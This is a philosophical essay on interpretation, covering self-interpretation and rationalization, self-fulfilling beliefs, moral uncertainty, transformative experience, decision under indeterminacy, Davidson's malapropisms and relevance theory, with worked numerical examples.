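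For example, a cook may soak dried beans overnight only because her mother did. When her son asks why, she says it must make them cook faster. She had never thought about it before, so this wasn't her reason. But families tend to keep habits that work, so the belief is probably true, and she can now apply it to chickpeas. She interprets her own behaviour much as an observer would interpret someone else's, except that she then uses the beliefs and desires she has attributed to herself.

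In a commentary, Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka objected that rationalization sometimes helps people by making their beliefs less accurate. They suggested that its main benefit is to make people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners in cooperation. The two proposals can both be right about different cases. Someone who refuses to lend money and then decides that the borrower was dishonest has learned nothing about the borrower, but his friends now know roughly what he will do next time. The experiments with swapped faces and altered answers don't help to decide between the proposals, because participants explained choices that nobody had made, which contained no information to extract. An ability that is useful when people explain their real behaviour could still go wrong when an experimenter tricks them.

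tsvibt goes further, since on his hypothesis people adopt whatever goal would make their past behaviour coherent. He compares this to performing inverse reinforcement learning on oneself, with the difference that the person then trains himself on the reward function he has found. The process also repeats. Goals that someone adopts this year affect how he behaves, and next year he interprets that behaviour in turn. On this account, a mind that starts with only reflexes and simple drives could gradually acquire goals that nothing had built into it. Unlike the cook, such a person need not be recovering anything. Many goals would make sense of his past, and before he adopted one of them he may have had none.

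tsvibt admits that it isn't obvious how to derive distinctive predictions from the hypothesis, and he shows how easily it can explain too much. Infants pay special attention to snakes, and many adults fear them. Perhaps people notice their own interest, conclude that snakes are important, and guess that this is because they are dangerous. But they could equally have guessed that snakes are good to eat. Infants also pay special attention to faces, which most adults don't fear. He asks what the hypothesis would *not* explain. Some evidence also points the other way, since people who have done something good sometimes treat it as permission to do something bad afterwards.

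He does suggest a way to distinguish the hypothesis from one rival, that people only act as if they hold a value to impress others. The two predict the same behaviour in public. When nobody is watching, someone who has adopted the value should keep acting on it, while someone who is signalling has less reason to. But someone who is signalling may still act on the value in private, out of worry about getting caught or as practice for the next audience, which weakens the test. If people act on a value in private with probability 0.9 when they have adopted it and 0.6 when they are signalling, each observation of them doing so favours adoption by only 3 to 2.

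For Cushman and tsvibt, an interpretation comes first and a new desire follows. Charles Taylor argued in his essay *Self-Interpreting Animals* that some feelings and desires consist partly of how a person understands them. A man who is ashamed of his accent sees it as lowering him in the eyes of others. If he comes to see that there is nothing wrong with it, he changes the shame rather than describing it more accurately. The shame goes away, or it becomes an awkwardness that he no longer thinks is justified.

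Taylor thought people can be wrong about themselves. A person can be deluded about what he feels, and the delusion can distort the feeling itself. The claim that a self-interpretation is part of what it interprets is plausible for shame, which nobody could feel without some thought about how he appears to others. It is less plausible for thirst or a liking for sugar, so whether it holds probably varies from one desire to another. Experiments like the Swedish one can't test the claim directly, because the ratings would look the same whether a person's changed view of himself caused his new attitude or was part of it.

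### Two beliefs that both come true

A small example shows why a self-fulfilling interpretation is a problem for updating. Suppose the man with the dessert trolley takes his expectations as a guide to what he wants. If he thinks he will probably eat cake tomorrow, he concludes that he likes it and waits for the trolley, and he then eats cake on 90% of days. If he thinks he probably won't, he concludes that he really wants apples and orders in the morning, and he then eats cake on only 20% of days, when he forgets to order. His credence that he will eat cake tomorrow therefore affects how likely he is to do so:

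| His credence that he will eat cake | Actual probability | Is the credence accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | No, too high |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | No, too low |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |

Exactly two credences, 0.2 and 0.9, are accurate, and each is accurate only if he holds it. Both are also stable. If he starts at 0.6 and keeps a record, he will find that he eats more cake than he expected, and his credence will rise towards 0.9. If he starts at 0.4, he will find that he eats less than he expected, and his credence will fall towards 0.2. Either way, he will correctly feel that experience has confirmed his view of himself. His feelings may also fit this view, if he enjoys the cake in the first case and regrets his lapses in the second.

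More evidence doesn't help him choose. Even if he knew every figure in the table, he would know only that 0.2 and 0.9 are both available. He can use conditionalization to work out what to expect once he has learned which interpretation he holds, but not to decide which to adopt.

The waiter doesn't have this difficulty. If he thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the man will decide he likes cake, he should expect the man to eat it with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. The man can't adopt this figure as his own credence, because doing so would lead him to wait for the trolley, and the probability that he eats the cake would then be 0.9. So in a case like this, interpreting oneself differs from interpreting someone else, even if both people have the same information.

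As with the agent who has to guess at unclear signals, a Bayesian can use decision theory to make the choice, but then the man doesn't arrive at his interpretation by updating alone. Evidence still limits the choice. If he decided that he liked cake and then found it sickly every day, he would have to give the idea up. If his expectations mattered less, so that he ate cake on 60% of days when he expected to and 55% when he didn't, only a credence of 0.6 would be accurate. Any credence below one half would be too low, and he would correct it as he saw how often he ate cake. There can be several stable beliefs only where the belief affects his behaviour strongly enough.

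The Swedish experiment gives a rough idea of how strong such effects are. The original answers were on average 23 points from the middle of the scale, and the tablet moved the false ones to about 25 points on the other side, a change of about 48 points. A week later, ratings had shifted by about a tenth of that distance overall. Where people had accepted the false answer, ratings had shifted about 13 points more than where people had corrected it, or a little over a quarter of the distance. If people's beliefs about their opinions followed those shifts, and each change in belief moved the opinion by a quarter as much, the effect would shrink from 48 points to 12, then 3, and soon vanish, so on these figures the original belief is the only stable one.

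But these people received one false answer and went home. Someone who concludes that he cares about a cause may join a group, make friends there and give up other things for it, and each of these makes his belief more likely to become true. The experiments don't measure an effect of that size. In such cases a person is most likely to face two views of himself, each of which would come true if he adopted it. He could choose by asking which of the two lives he would prefer, though his answer may depend on which he has already begun to live.

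## Whether unfamiliar values leave us uncertain or leave the matter open

The man with the dessert trolley knows what apples and cake are like, but it is harder to judge whether something is good when it is new. Suppose doctors develop a procedure that lets two people feel each other's moods directly for the rest of their lives, and a couple who value closeness have to decide whether to have it. They can ask about side effects and how other couples have got on. They may still be unable to say whether it would bring them closer or destroy something they valued about being close, which was choosing what to tell each other.

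*Desiderata for the (Possible) General Theory of Interpretation* claims that no form of uncertainty fully accounts for the agent's difficulty in such cases, and that the agent therefore has to settle on an interpretation. It lists uncertainty about the facts, about one's own place in the world, and about the results of reasoning one hasn't yet done. The list ends with "or whatever" and doesn't name moral uncertainty, the explanation a Bayesian would try first.

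### Credences in moral theories

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that people should treat uncertainty about what matters in much the same way as uncertainty about facts. An agent gives a credence to each moral theory she takes seriously. Each theory gives each option a degree of choiceworthiness, which measures how strongly the theory favours choosing that option. If she can compare these degrees across theories, she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

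In one of their examples, a doctor called Susan has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne, but with a disability that halves her welfare, or it would cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits it, both will survive with slightly less than half their full welfare. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as a human's:

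| Option | Only human welfare counts | Both count equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Neither theory ranks splitting first, but both rank it a close second. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan would be reckless to do anything else.

They reject the simpler rule of following the theory one finds most probable, partly because its result depends on how one counts theories. Under that rule, someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If she then noticed that utilitarianism comes in two versions and gave each 0.3, she would have to follow the rival instead. The expected choiceworthiness of her options would stay the same if the two versions agreed about them.

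To add up the columns, Susan has to treat a point on one theory as worth some number of points on the other. This is easy here because both theories value Anne's welfare in the same way. The exact rate also makes little difference, since splitting remains the best option if a point in the second column is worth anything from about 0.02 to 24.5 points in the first. Other choices depend much more on the exchange rate. The book describes a woman who isn't sure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realization. If one life offers her nearly the maximum of both, she should clearly take it. But if it offered only half of each, she would need to know how much pleasure a given amount of self-realization is worth, and there may be no answer. MacAskill and colleagues count such cases among the most serious problems for their approach, and they draw on voting theory to handle theories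 they can't compare.

Susan also needs a list of theories. The couple could give 0.5 credence to the view that closeness means knowing what the other person feels, and 0.5 to the view that it means choosing to share feelings. But nobody had much reason to separate these views before the procedure existed. If the couple reserve some credence for a theory they haven't thought of, they can't say how choiceworthy the procedure is according to that theory. So they have to think of at least two readings of their own value before they can calculate anything. After they have done so, moral uncertainty is a natural description of their position, and the note's claim holds only if that description leaves something out.

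### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't make some choices in the usual way, by calculating how much we would value each outcome. A person learns something from an epistemically transformative experience that she couldn't have learned without it. Having a child is such an experience for some people. To work out whether to adopt, a woman needs to know how much she would value being a parent, and perhaps she can learn that only by being a parent. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) calls this gap "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value".

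Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, sets out a reply that he and several others have made, which is that the woman can treat her future utility as something else she is uncertain about. Suppose she learns that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If she takes these shares as her credences and is sure that her application will succeed, the expected utility of applying is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12, or −0.8. If not applying is worth 0, she should not apply.

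Paul accepts that the woman can do this calculation, but thinks it would alienate her from her own decision. In a passage Pettigrew quotes, Paul warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". This is a worry about whose decision it is, and people who have taken good advice may not share it. Pettigrew adds that Paul's argument shows only that the woman doesn't *know* the utility before she chooses, not that there is no utility to know. So this part of Paul's case describes uncertainty that is unusually hard to resolve.

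*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) separately treats Paul's other challenge, which concerns personally transformative experiences, those that change what a person values. Suppose a woman who loves her independence values parenthood at −4, but is certain that she would value it at 8 if she had a child. If she gives her later view a weight of w and her present view the rest, parenthood is worth 8w − 4(1 − w), which is positive when w is above 1/3. She knows both utilities, so she can't find out what w should be by learning more about parents. She could treat w as her credence that only the later view counts, but that assumes there is a right answer, which someone who thinks the matter is open denies. This case supports the note's claim better than the first one does, although the difficulty comes from the change in her values and would remain even if nothing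 about parenthood surprised her.

### Learning a value and filling one in

People also set out to acquire values. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet say what is good about the music, and a good grade alone would leave her disappointed. Callard says the student acts on a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason, based on a value she so far grasps only in part. The student regards her present view as defective and expects the class to improve it. In that respect she resembles someone who is uncertain, but she can't list the rival hypotheses about what makes the music good, because she is taking the class to understand them.

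David Wiggins described a different kind of deliberation in the 1970s. A man who wants an interesting holiday has only a vague description of his end, so he has to work out what would count as an interesting holiday before he looks for the means to it. Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his account, a person specifies an end by adding detail to it, such as how, when or with whom to pursue it, and judges the result by how well it fits with her other ends.

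The couple could specify closeness as "knowing each other's moods because we tell each other", which fits their wish for some privacy, or as "knowing each other's moods, however we come to know them", which fits their wish never to misunderstand each other. Fit with their other ends rules out some specifications, but it may not decide between these two if they care equally about privacy and understanding. Callard's student expects to find out that she was missing something, whereas the man who decides on a walking holiday needn't think a week of museums would have been a mistake.

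### Acting when no fact settles the matter

In 1945 Friedrich Waismann described how a concept can leave a new case open, a feature he called open texture. Suppose the cat next door grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. The rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether it is still a cat. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People hesitate over the word "heap" in everyday cases, and a stricter rule could end that hesitation, but no set of rules can provide for every surprise. If "closeness" has an open texture, the couple may know everything about the procedure and their own past attitudes, and still find that none of it settles whether the procedure would bring them closer.

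Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory of how to act in such a position. His main example is a machine called the Cabinet, which he takes from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha goes in, a man called Omega comes out, and the changes in between are such that no fact settles whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, he can pay for an investment that will make Omega rich, or he can spend the money on a party. Williams gives the outcomes these utilities:

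| Option | Alpha is Omega | Alpha isn't Omega | Expected utility at a credence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Hold the party | 10 | −90 | −40 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, he should invest, however many times he faced the choice. Investing gains him 90 if he survives and costs him 10 if he doesn't, so he should invest whenever his credence in surviving is above 0.1.

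Under indeterminacy, Williams considers each sharpening separately instead of combining the columns. A sharpening is a way of making the matter precise that fits all the facts. An act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or hold the party. Williams adds that Alpha should pick between them at random, with chances that match the share of sharpenings on which each act is best. If half the sharpenings count Alpha as Omega, he invests half the time.

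Alpha must then stick to his choice. Suppose he invests, and the broker offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. If he chose afresh, he might accept and end up with 5 or −95. Simply holding the party would have given him 10 or −90, so he would be worse off whoever Omega is. To prevent this, Williams has Alpha drop every sharpening that didn't recommend what he did. Once he has invested, he acts as if Omega is him and refuses the broker's offer.

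Indeterminacy differs most from a credence of 0.5 when a compromise is available. If Susan's table represented indeterminacy about whether Charlotte's welfare counts, one sharpening would favour giving the whole vial to Anne and the other would favour giving it to Charlotte. Neither favours splitting it, so by Williams's rule she may not split it. Williams draws the same conclusion about a patient when no fact settles whether he is alive or dead. His doctors may give him the excellent, expensive treatment or none at all, but not the cheap, mediocre one, which might well be best if they were merely uncertain.

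This is difficult to accept in Susan's case. It would require her to let one patient die to raise the total by a point or two on one way of counting, when she knows that nothing favours that way over the other. Williams's rule also forbids Alpha to decide by tossing a coin, even if someone pays him a little to do so, because on each sharpening one of the options is better than a coin toss between the two. Yet he may choose at random himself, with the same chances. Williams finds this bias "both intriguing and puzzling", but sees no argument that it is wrong. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to his theory and offers alternatives. She denies that any norms of rationality essentially link an agent at one time to the same agent at another, whereas Williams relies on earlier choices to constrain later ones. One can accept that a credence of 0.5 misdescribes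 Alpha's situation without accepting Williams's ban on compromise.

In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams extends his theory to people whose values support conflicting choices, which he treats as a case of indeterminacy. If he is right, the theory applies to the couple even if "closeness" is perfectly precise, provided that no fact settles how to weigh closeness against privacy.

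### Interpreting by making up one's mind

When Alpha drops some of the sharpenings, he may only be keeping track of what he has done so that his later acts are consistent with it. Williams prefers a bolder account, in which Alpha makes up his mind and comes to believe that he is Omega. Alpha knows his choice was arbitrary, but a critic who called it irrational would be relying on a different sharpening with no better support.

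Here Alpha adopts a reading without any evidence for it and then uses it to guide his actions. This is close to what the note's author says agents must do when they meet something radically new. But Williams still represents Alpha's state of mind with probabilities, using a set of credence functions, one for each sharpening, and each function obeys the probability rules. Williams also sketches how Alpha could treat his change of mind as a response to evidence. If Alpha assumes that he acts rationally and observes that he has invested, he can rule out the sharpenings on which investing was irrational. This update is legitimate, but Alpha has the evidence only because he picked a reading. So indeterminacy counts against representing an agent with a single credence function much more than it counts against the probability rules.

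### Values that extend to new things

*Ah Motiva 2*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), discusses novelty in relation to values. It starts from the problem of building a highly capable artificial mind whose ultimate effects its human operators can determine. Benson-Tilsen says that the present idea of values is only a promising starting point, which people will have to revise as they work on the problem.

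He argues that a value has to refer to something. To like blueberries, a person has to know what blueberries are, and she learns this by seeing, picking and eating them. Referring to something real also commits her to whatever it turns out to be, including features she hasn't discovered yet. A value therefore can't come with a complete list of the cases it covers.

Benson-Tilsen's main example is valuing parliamentary government. Someone with this value wants people to settle whatever questions arise by debate, persuasion and negotiation, but needn't want any particular budget or law. He calls this a process value, because it concerns how to decide. An observer could work out a ranking of outcomes from the parliament's decisions afterwards, but might have to simulate the whole debate to do so in advance. A process value also has to adapt to new ways of thinking. If a parliament can't understand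 a powerful new technology, people or institutions that do understand it can take control, and the value won't last.

The essay doesn't discuss whether such values leave an agent uncertain or leave the matter open, but its examples bear on the question. Suppose a parliament has to rule on the procedure for sharing moods. A journalist can be 70% confident that it will vote in favour, but an undecided member can't use that figure to decide how to vote, much as the man with the trolley couldn't adopt the waiter's estimate. If the result depends on who speaks first, there may have been no fact before the debate about what the parliament's values implied for the procedure, beyond the chances of each result.

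Corrigibility, another of the essay's examples, fits uncertainty better. A corrigible agent regards itself as the flawed product of people who were trying to do something difficult. It treats its own goals as rough approximations of a goal it doesn't know, so it sees its confidence in a plan as a possible sign that they built it wrong. This makes sense only if the agent thinks its current judgement of what is good could be mistaken.

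### Could inquiry show that a verdict was mistaken?

That possibility offers a way to tell the two accounts apart. If the couple are uncertain, their verdict can be right or wrong, and enough inquiry could in principle show that an earlier one was wrong. If the matter is open, later reflection can lead them to a different verdict but can't correct the earlier one.

*Moral Uncertainty* describes a case in which Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she concluded after long thought about chimpanzees. MacAskill and colleagues think she should obviously pay. If the letter were certain to be right, she would give the drug to Anne or to Charlotte accordingly and score 50 or 100. That averages 75, which is 1.5 points more than she expects from splitting the drug. But if no fact settles how much chimpanzees matter, she would learn from the letter only which view she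 came to hold. Another future self might have reached the opposite view after equally careful thought. The letter's arguments could still be worth reading, but she would have no reason to defer to its conclusion.

Being glad of a choice isn't enough to show that it was right. Couples who have the procedure may say that they were foolish to hesitate, and couples who refuse it may say that they had a lucky escape, perhaps only because each group has come to prefer the life it has. It would be better evidence of a mistake if one group could point to something that the other had overlooked and would care about, for instance that people who feel each other's moods soon stop asking what caused them. Agreement between people who started with different views would also help, though they might share a bias.

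Neither test is conclusive, because a question that nobody has answered may still have an answer. The couple can therefore be uncertain whether the matter is open, and have an ordinary credence that it is. Unless they are sure it is open, they have a reason to investigate before they pick, as long as waiting does little harm.

They also have a reason to remember that they chose their reading. If there was already a fact about what closeness meant to them, and they forget the choice and treat their reading as what it always meant, they make the same mistake as an agent who stores an ambiguous signal as a clear one. If the matter was open, they lose nothing by forgetting.

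## What a general theory of interpretation would have to explain

It isn't obvious that one theory could cover a couple interpreting closeness, a man interpreting a text message and an observer interpreting a thermostat. *Desiderata for the (Possible) General Theory of Interpretation* contains cases for such a theory but doesn't list requirements, though the cases suggest at least seven.

### Seven requirements

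A theory has to specify what an agent interprets, which readings it can choose from and what interpreting produces. The man who reads "fine" might settle on one mood for his friend, assign a credence to each of several moods, or come to see the exchange in a way that makes her mood matter. Explaining how he reaches a credence of 0.61 that she is annoyed doesn't explain why he had credences about her mood rather than about her phone's battery.

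Several readings usually fit, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. tsvibt quotes Sam Eisenstat's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion". Plausible criteria can conflict. Dennett holds that it makes sense to treat a system as an agent if doing so improves one's predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead proposes checking whether the system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal and acting optimally on them. A thermostat might meet this second criterion even if treating it as an agent doesn't improve one's predictions.

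The theory should also predict when an agent commits to one reading. A doctor who is 70% sure that a shadow is a tumour can order a biopsy without committing to either reading, because the biopsy makes sense whatever the shadow is. A teacher has to give an unclear answer some mark, and most people who look at the photograph of the dress see one pair of colours whether they want to or not.

Agents revise their readings, and the order of events sometimes affects the result. Sabeen should reach the same credence whether she sees the coloured cube or the trick lamp first. But an agent that keeps only its readings can reach opposite conclusions when the same signals arrive in a different order, because it no longer has the original signals to reinterpret. Order can also be part of the signal. "She apologised and he left" suggests a different course of events from "He left and she apologised".

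Interpretation has to stop somewhere. If a pupil had to interpret the rule for the series 2, 4, 6, 8 before he could continue it, he would also have to interpret his interpretation, and so on without end. A general theory therefore needs to identify what an agent can do without interpreting anything.

Sometimes interpreting something changes it. The man with the dessert trolley eats more cake once he believes that he likes it, so a theory that assumes his tastes stay the same while he interprets them will be wrong about him.

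A general theory would also have to explain how people use their interpretations to update their credences, since they can lose information when they do. In the missile experiment, about a third of those who gave graded probabilities for who had launched the missile then updated as if they were certain.

### How the candidates compare

Five accounts are precise enough to test against these requirements. In the table, "yes" means only that an account gives an answer, which may be a bad one.

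| Requirement | Meaning as a latent variable | Jeffrey conditioning with an input rule | Double updating | Interpretation in model theory | Formal intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, possible readings and outputs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Criterion for choosing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| When to commit | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Revision and order | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
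| Where interpretation stops | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Readings that change their object | No | No | No | No | No |
| Passage into credences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Treating meaning as a latent variable works well once someone has supplied the possible meanings. The agent never has to settle on one of them, but for an ideal agent this may be no loss. Suppose that an unnecessary apology would lower the man's utility by 1 and that failing to apologise to an annoyed friend would lower it by 3. He should apologise whenever his credence that she is annoyed is above 0.25, so at 0.61 he can apologise without deciding what she meant. Settling on one meaning needs explaining mainly in agents that, like people, can't store or use all their credences.

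Double updating explains commitment, but the way it turns readings into credences makes the agent overconfident. Jeffrey conditioning has the opposite strengths. It lets an experience shift credences before the agent has interpreted anything, which gives interpretation a place to stop, but it needs an input rule to determine the size of the shift. Existing rules either ignore background beliefs, as Field's does, or rely on pairs or probabilities that they don't explain.

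Model theory provides an exact test of whether a translation preserves what the agent already accepts. The test applies to whole theories, not to signals, and an agent can't use it to decide which of its old claims to give up.

The formal intentional stance is the only one of the five accounts that doesn't need a list of readings in advance, since the observer can devise a reading to fit the behaviour. The drawback is that every system has some permissible interpretation. McGregor and colleagues see the lack of a unique interpretation as a strength, because it reflects the observer's freedom in taking the stance.

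*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also shows mathematically that an observer can carry an attribution forward. If a system's behaviour is optimal for a believed environment, then after the system acts and receives an input, its behaviour is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update uses value-laden filtering, which proceeds as if the system had not yet succeeded. However, this guarantee can fail for systems with limited memory, the systems for which commitment matters most.

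None of the five accounts covers readings that change the object being interpreted, because each treats that object as fixed during interpretation. A theory could add a rule for how the object depends on the reading, but it would also need a criterion for cases like the man with the trolley, where more than one reading would come true.

A 2026 proposal on the internet forum LessWrong begins by defining what counts as an interpretation. A belief or other mental state belongs to a person's interpretation of something to the extent that it is about that thing's content, comes from an effort to understand that content, and gets its information from the thing itself. If someone has picked up his views on communism from years of television rants, without reading anything about it, those views score high on the first two criteria and low on the third.

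This addresses the first requirement by separating an interpretation from other thoughts that a book or a remark prompts. The third dimension could also help with the last requirement. If a teacher bases her mark for an unclear answer more on her opinion of the student than on the answer, the mark should count for little as new evidence about the student. The definition doesn't supply a criterion for choosing between readings or explain when to commit to one. It also fits awkwardly with Gadamer's claim that readers always bring prior judgements with them, since he holds that those judgements make a reading possible.

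### Davidson's case against a theory

Davidson argued in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) that no strict rules lead a hearer to the right reading even of speech. Speech looks like the easiest case for a general theory, because speakers usually want to be understood.

Davidson's title, "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs", contains malapropisms, which are wrong words that sound like the right ones. Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop uses the phrase to mean "a nice arrangement of epithets", and hearers understand her although they have never learned that "epitaphs" can mean epithets. Davidson thinks something similar happens all the time, with new names, nicknames, slips of the tongue and invented words.

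Davidson distinguishes between what he calls prior and passing theories. A hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared to interpret a speaker before she speaks, and his passing theory is how he does interpret her on that occasion. The speaker's prior theory is how she believes he is prepared to interpret her, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use. They understand each other if their passing theories coincide. Neither of them learned the passing theory in advance, and their prior theories may differ, so successful communication doesn't require a set of conventions that both people knew beforehand.

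Davidson argues that even if a speaker and hearer shared something more general, such as a basic grammar with rules for extending it, that wouldn't by itself provide the meaning of a particular remark. He adds that this framework may also differ from person to person. He concludes that people reach passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", and that nobody could reduce this to rules any more than they could the invention of scientific theories.

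Lepore and Ludwig report Michael Dummett's objection that this argument, if successful, would undercut Davidson's own programme in the philosophy of language. Davidson had long argued that a finite set of rules for working out the meanings of sentences from their parts would be enough to interpret a speaker. He doesn't abandon this idea. Someone who understands Mrs Malaprop has to give her word "epitaphs" the whole logical role that "epithets" has for other people, so a passing theory must contain such rules. But he denies that there are rules for arriving at a passing theory.

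A Bayesian can model at least some of what happens. In another of Davidson's examples, a speaker says "Lead the way and we'll precede". Suppose that one speaker in 50 says "precede" for "proceed", and that such a speaker is 500 times as likely as anyone else to make this remark. Hearing it then raises the odds that the speaker meant "proceed" from 1:49 to about 10:1. The hearer still has to think of "proceed", which the similar sound makes easy. But Davidson points out that hearers can manage without similar sounds, and it is harder to explain how the right word comes to mind in those cases.

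Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) offer a broader reply in *From partners to populations*, which discusses experiments where one person repeatedly describes the same unfamiliar figures to another. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and need only "martini" after three to six repetitions. When Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener after six rounds in a 1992 study, speakers went back to longer descriptions. Listeners failed to understand only about 2.3% of the time, which is hard to attribute to luck.

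In Hawkins and colleagues' model, people have expectations about what a word means in their community and separate ones about what it means to a particular partner. Suppose a speaker calls a figure "martini". She thinks there is a 0.25 probability that 60% of people would understand straight away, and a 0.75 probability that only 20% would. Her credence that a stranger will understand is therefore 0.3. If one new partner understands, her credence for the next stranger should rise to 0.4, then to 0.5 after a second new partner understands and 0.56 after a third. She can be certain about a partner who has already understood while remaining cautious about strangers. The model fits a 2010 experiment in which people in communities of eight adapted to each partner at first but gradually carried their shared drawings over to new partners, although the study had only four communities.

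This model gives exact rules for something close to Davidson's passing theories. It also shows how interpreting a word in conversation can change what the word means. Two people come to use "martini" for the figure partly because each expects the other to take it that way, and "lamp" might have worked just as well. But the model needs a stock of possible meanings, so Davidson's comparison with scientific invention still applies to meanings nobody has thought of.

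Davidson's argument therefore counts against a theory that would mechanically produce the right reading of any remark, but it doesn't rule out a theory of what makes a reading good, how people test it and when they accept it. His own account of prior and passing theories is a modest start on such a theory.

### A general procedure for understanding speech

Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber think that hearers do follow a general procedure. In *Relevance Theory* (2004), they call an input relevant to someone if processing it together with what he already knows yields worthwhile conclusions. It is more relevant if it yields more such conclusions or takes less effort to process. A speaker who addresses someone invites him to expect that her words are worth his effort and as relevant as she is able and willing to make them.

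The hearer then considers readings in the order they come to mind, following a path of least effort, and stops at the first one that meets his expectations of relevance. Suppose Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her, and she answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter expects her to explain why John hasn't paid. He easily thinks of the idea that someone who forgets to go to a financial institution may be unable to repay a debt. This explains the missed payment, so he accepts that reading and never considers a river bank. He works out the meaning of "bank" and the point of the remark together, adjusting each to fit the other.

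It makes sense for a hearer to stop at the first satisfactory reading, because speakers try to choose words that are easy to understand. Suppose that two readings of Mary's words are equally probable before she speaks, and that one of them comes to mind first. If she means the less obvious one, she notices the risk of being misunderstood four times out of five and chooses other words. So when Peter hears the original words, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the obvious reading, a probability of 0.83. A doctor looking at a shadow on a scan has no such reason to trust the first reading that occurs to her, because nobody chose the shadow to be easy to understand. Wilson and Sperber accept that this advantage is specific to communication.

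Experimenters have tested the theory with the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1966. Participants see four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q". One side of each card shows whether P is true and the other shows whether Q is true, but participants see only one side. To check the rule, they should turn over the cards showing P and not-Q, since only these could reveal a violation. About 10% of people do this when the rule concerns arbitrary letters and numbers.

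Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, used a rule about travel, and Van der Henst and Sperber (2004), in *Testing the cognitive and communicative principles of relevance*, describe the results in detail. Participants imagined working for a travel agency and checking whether clients had followed the rule that if they travel to East Africa, they must have a cholera immunization. The cards showed a client going to Ethiopia, one going to Canada, one with a cholera immunization and one with none. In one version the rule was in force. In the other, the boss had learned that it no longer was, and worried that clients had had unnecessary injections. The question about the rule was the same in both:

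| Cards chosen | Rule in force | Rule no longer in force |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller to Ethiopia and client with no immunization | 62% | 15% |
| Traveller to Ethiopia and immunized client | 26% | 71% |
| Other | 12% | 14% |

Participants looked for what mattered in the story, even when this conflicted with the literal question. Relevance theory predicted the reversal, so the theory is more than a rough maxim that people can fit to any result afterwards. But the experiment doesn't show that people stop at the first satisfactory reading. Van der Henst and Sperber also acknowledge that it doesn't separate the role of effort from the role of worthwhile conclusions.

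Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, separately varied how easy a violation was to imagine and how much it mattered. Their rule was that if a machine printed a 6 on the front of a card, it printed an E on the back. They made a violation easier to imagine by limiting the machine to two numbers and two letters, so that the only forbidden card was a 6 with an A. They made violations matter more by saying that the machine had recently produced faulty cards. As they predicted, each change increased the number of correct choices, and people did best with both.

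Oaksford and Chater, in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, reply that relevance has a probabilistic explanation. Information gain is the amount by which someone expects an observation to reduce her uncertainty. If the boss wants to know who had an unnecessary injection, the immunized client's card can help answer her question, unlike the card of the client with no immunization. A Bayesian could therefore accept the cholera result too, once the story has determined the question.

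Relevance theory does better on commitment than the five accounts in the table because it specifies when the hearer should stop looking for readings and why. It does worse on credences, because Wilson and Sperber say that the accepted reading may be false but give no rule for how confident the hearer should be. They prefer to compare degrees of relevance rather than assign numbers. The procedure also considers readings in the order they come to mind, so it relies on the hearer's memory to supply them.

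### One process or only a word?

The four things that agents interpret differ in what makes a reading correct. The doctor's reading of a shadow is correct if it matches the patient's condition, and Peter's reading of Mary if it matches what she meant. The man's reading of his own tastes may become correct because he adopts it, and the couple's reading of closeness may have nothing to match. No single criterion covers all four readings, but a single process could still produce them.

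Hawkins and colleagues favour a single kind of process. They explain the learning of conventions by the same general mechanisms that people use to learn what the members of any group share and how each one differs. If interpretation as a whole works this way, habits should carry over from one kind of interpretation to another. Someone who settles too early on what a blurred picture shows should also settle too early on what a curt message means or why she lost her temper. Practice at keeping alternatives open in one case should help in the others.

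In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson argue that understanding a remark takes more than a general ability to read minds, because speech presents special challenges and has regularities of its own. If speech has a specialised process, that process could break down while the others still worked, so there should be people who have trouble understanding remarks but not other behaviour, or the reverse.

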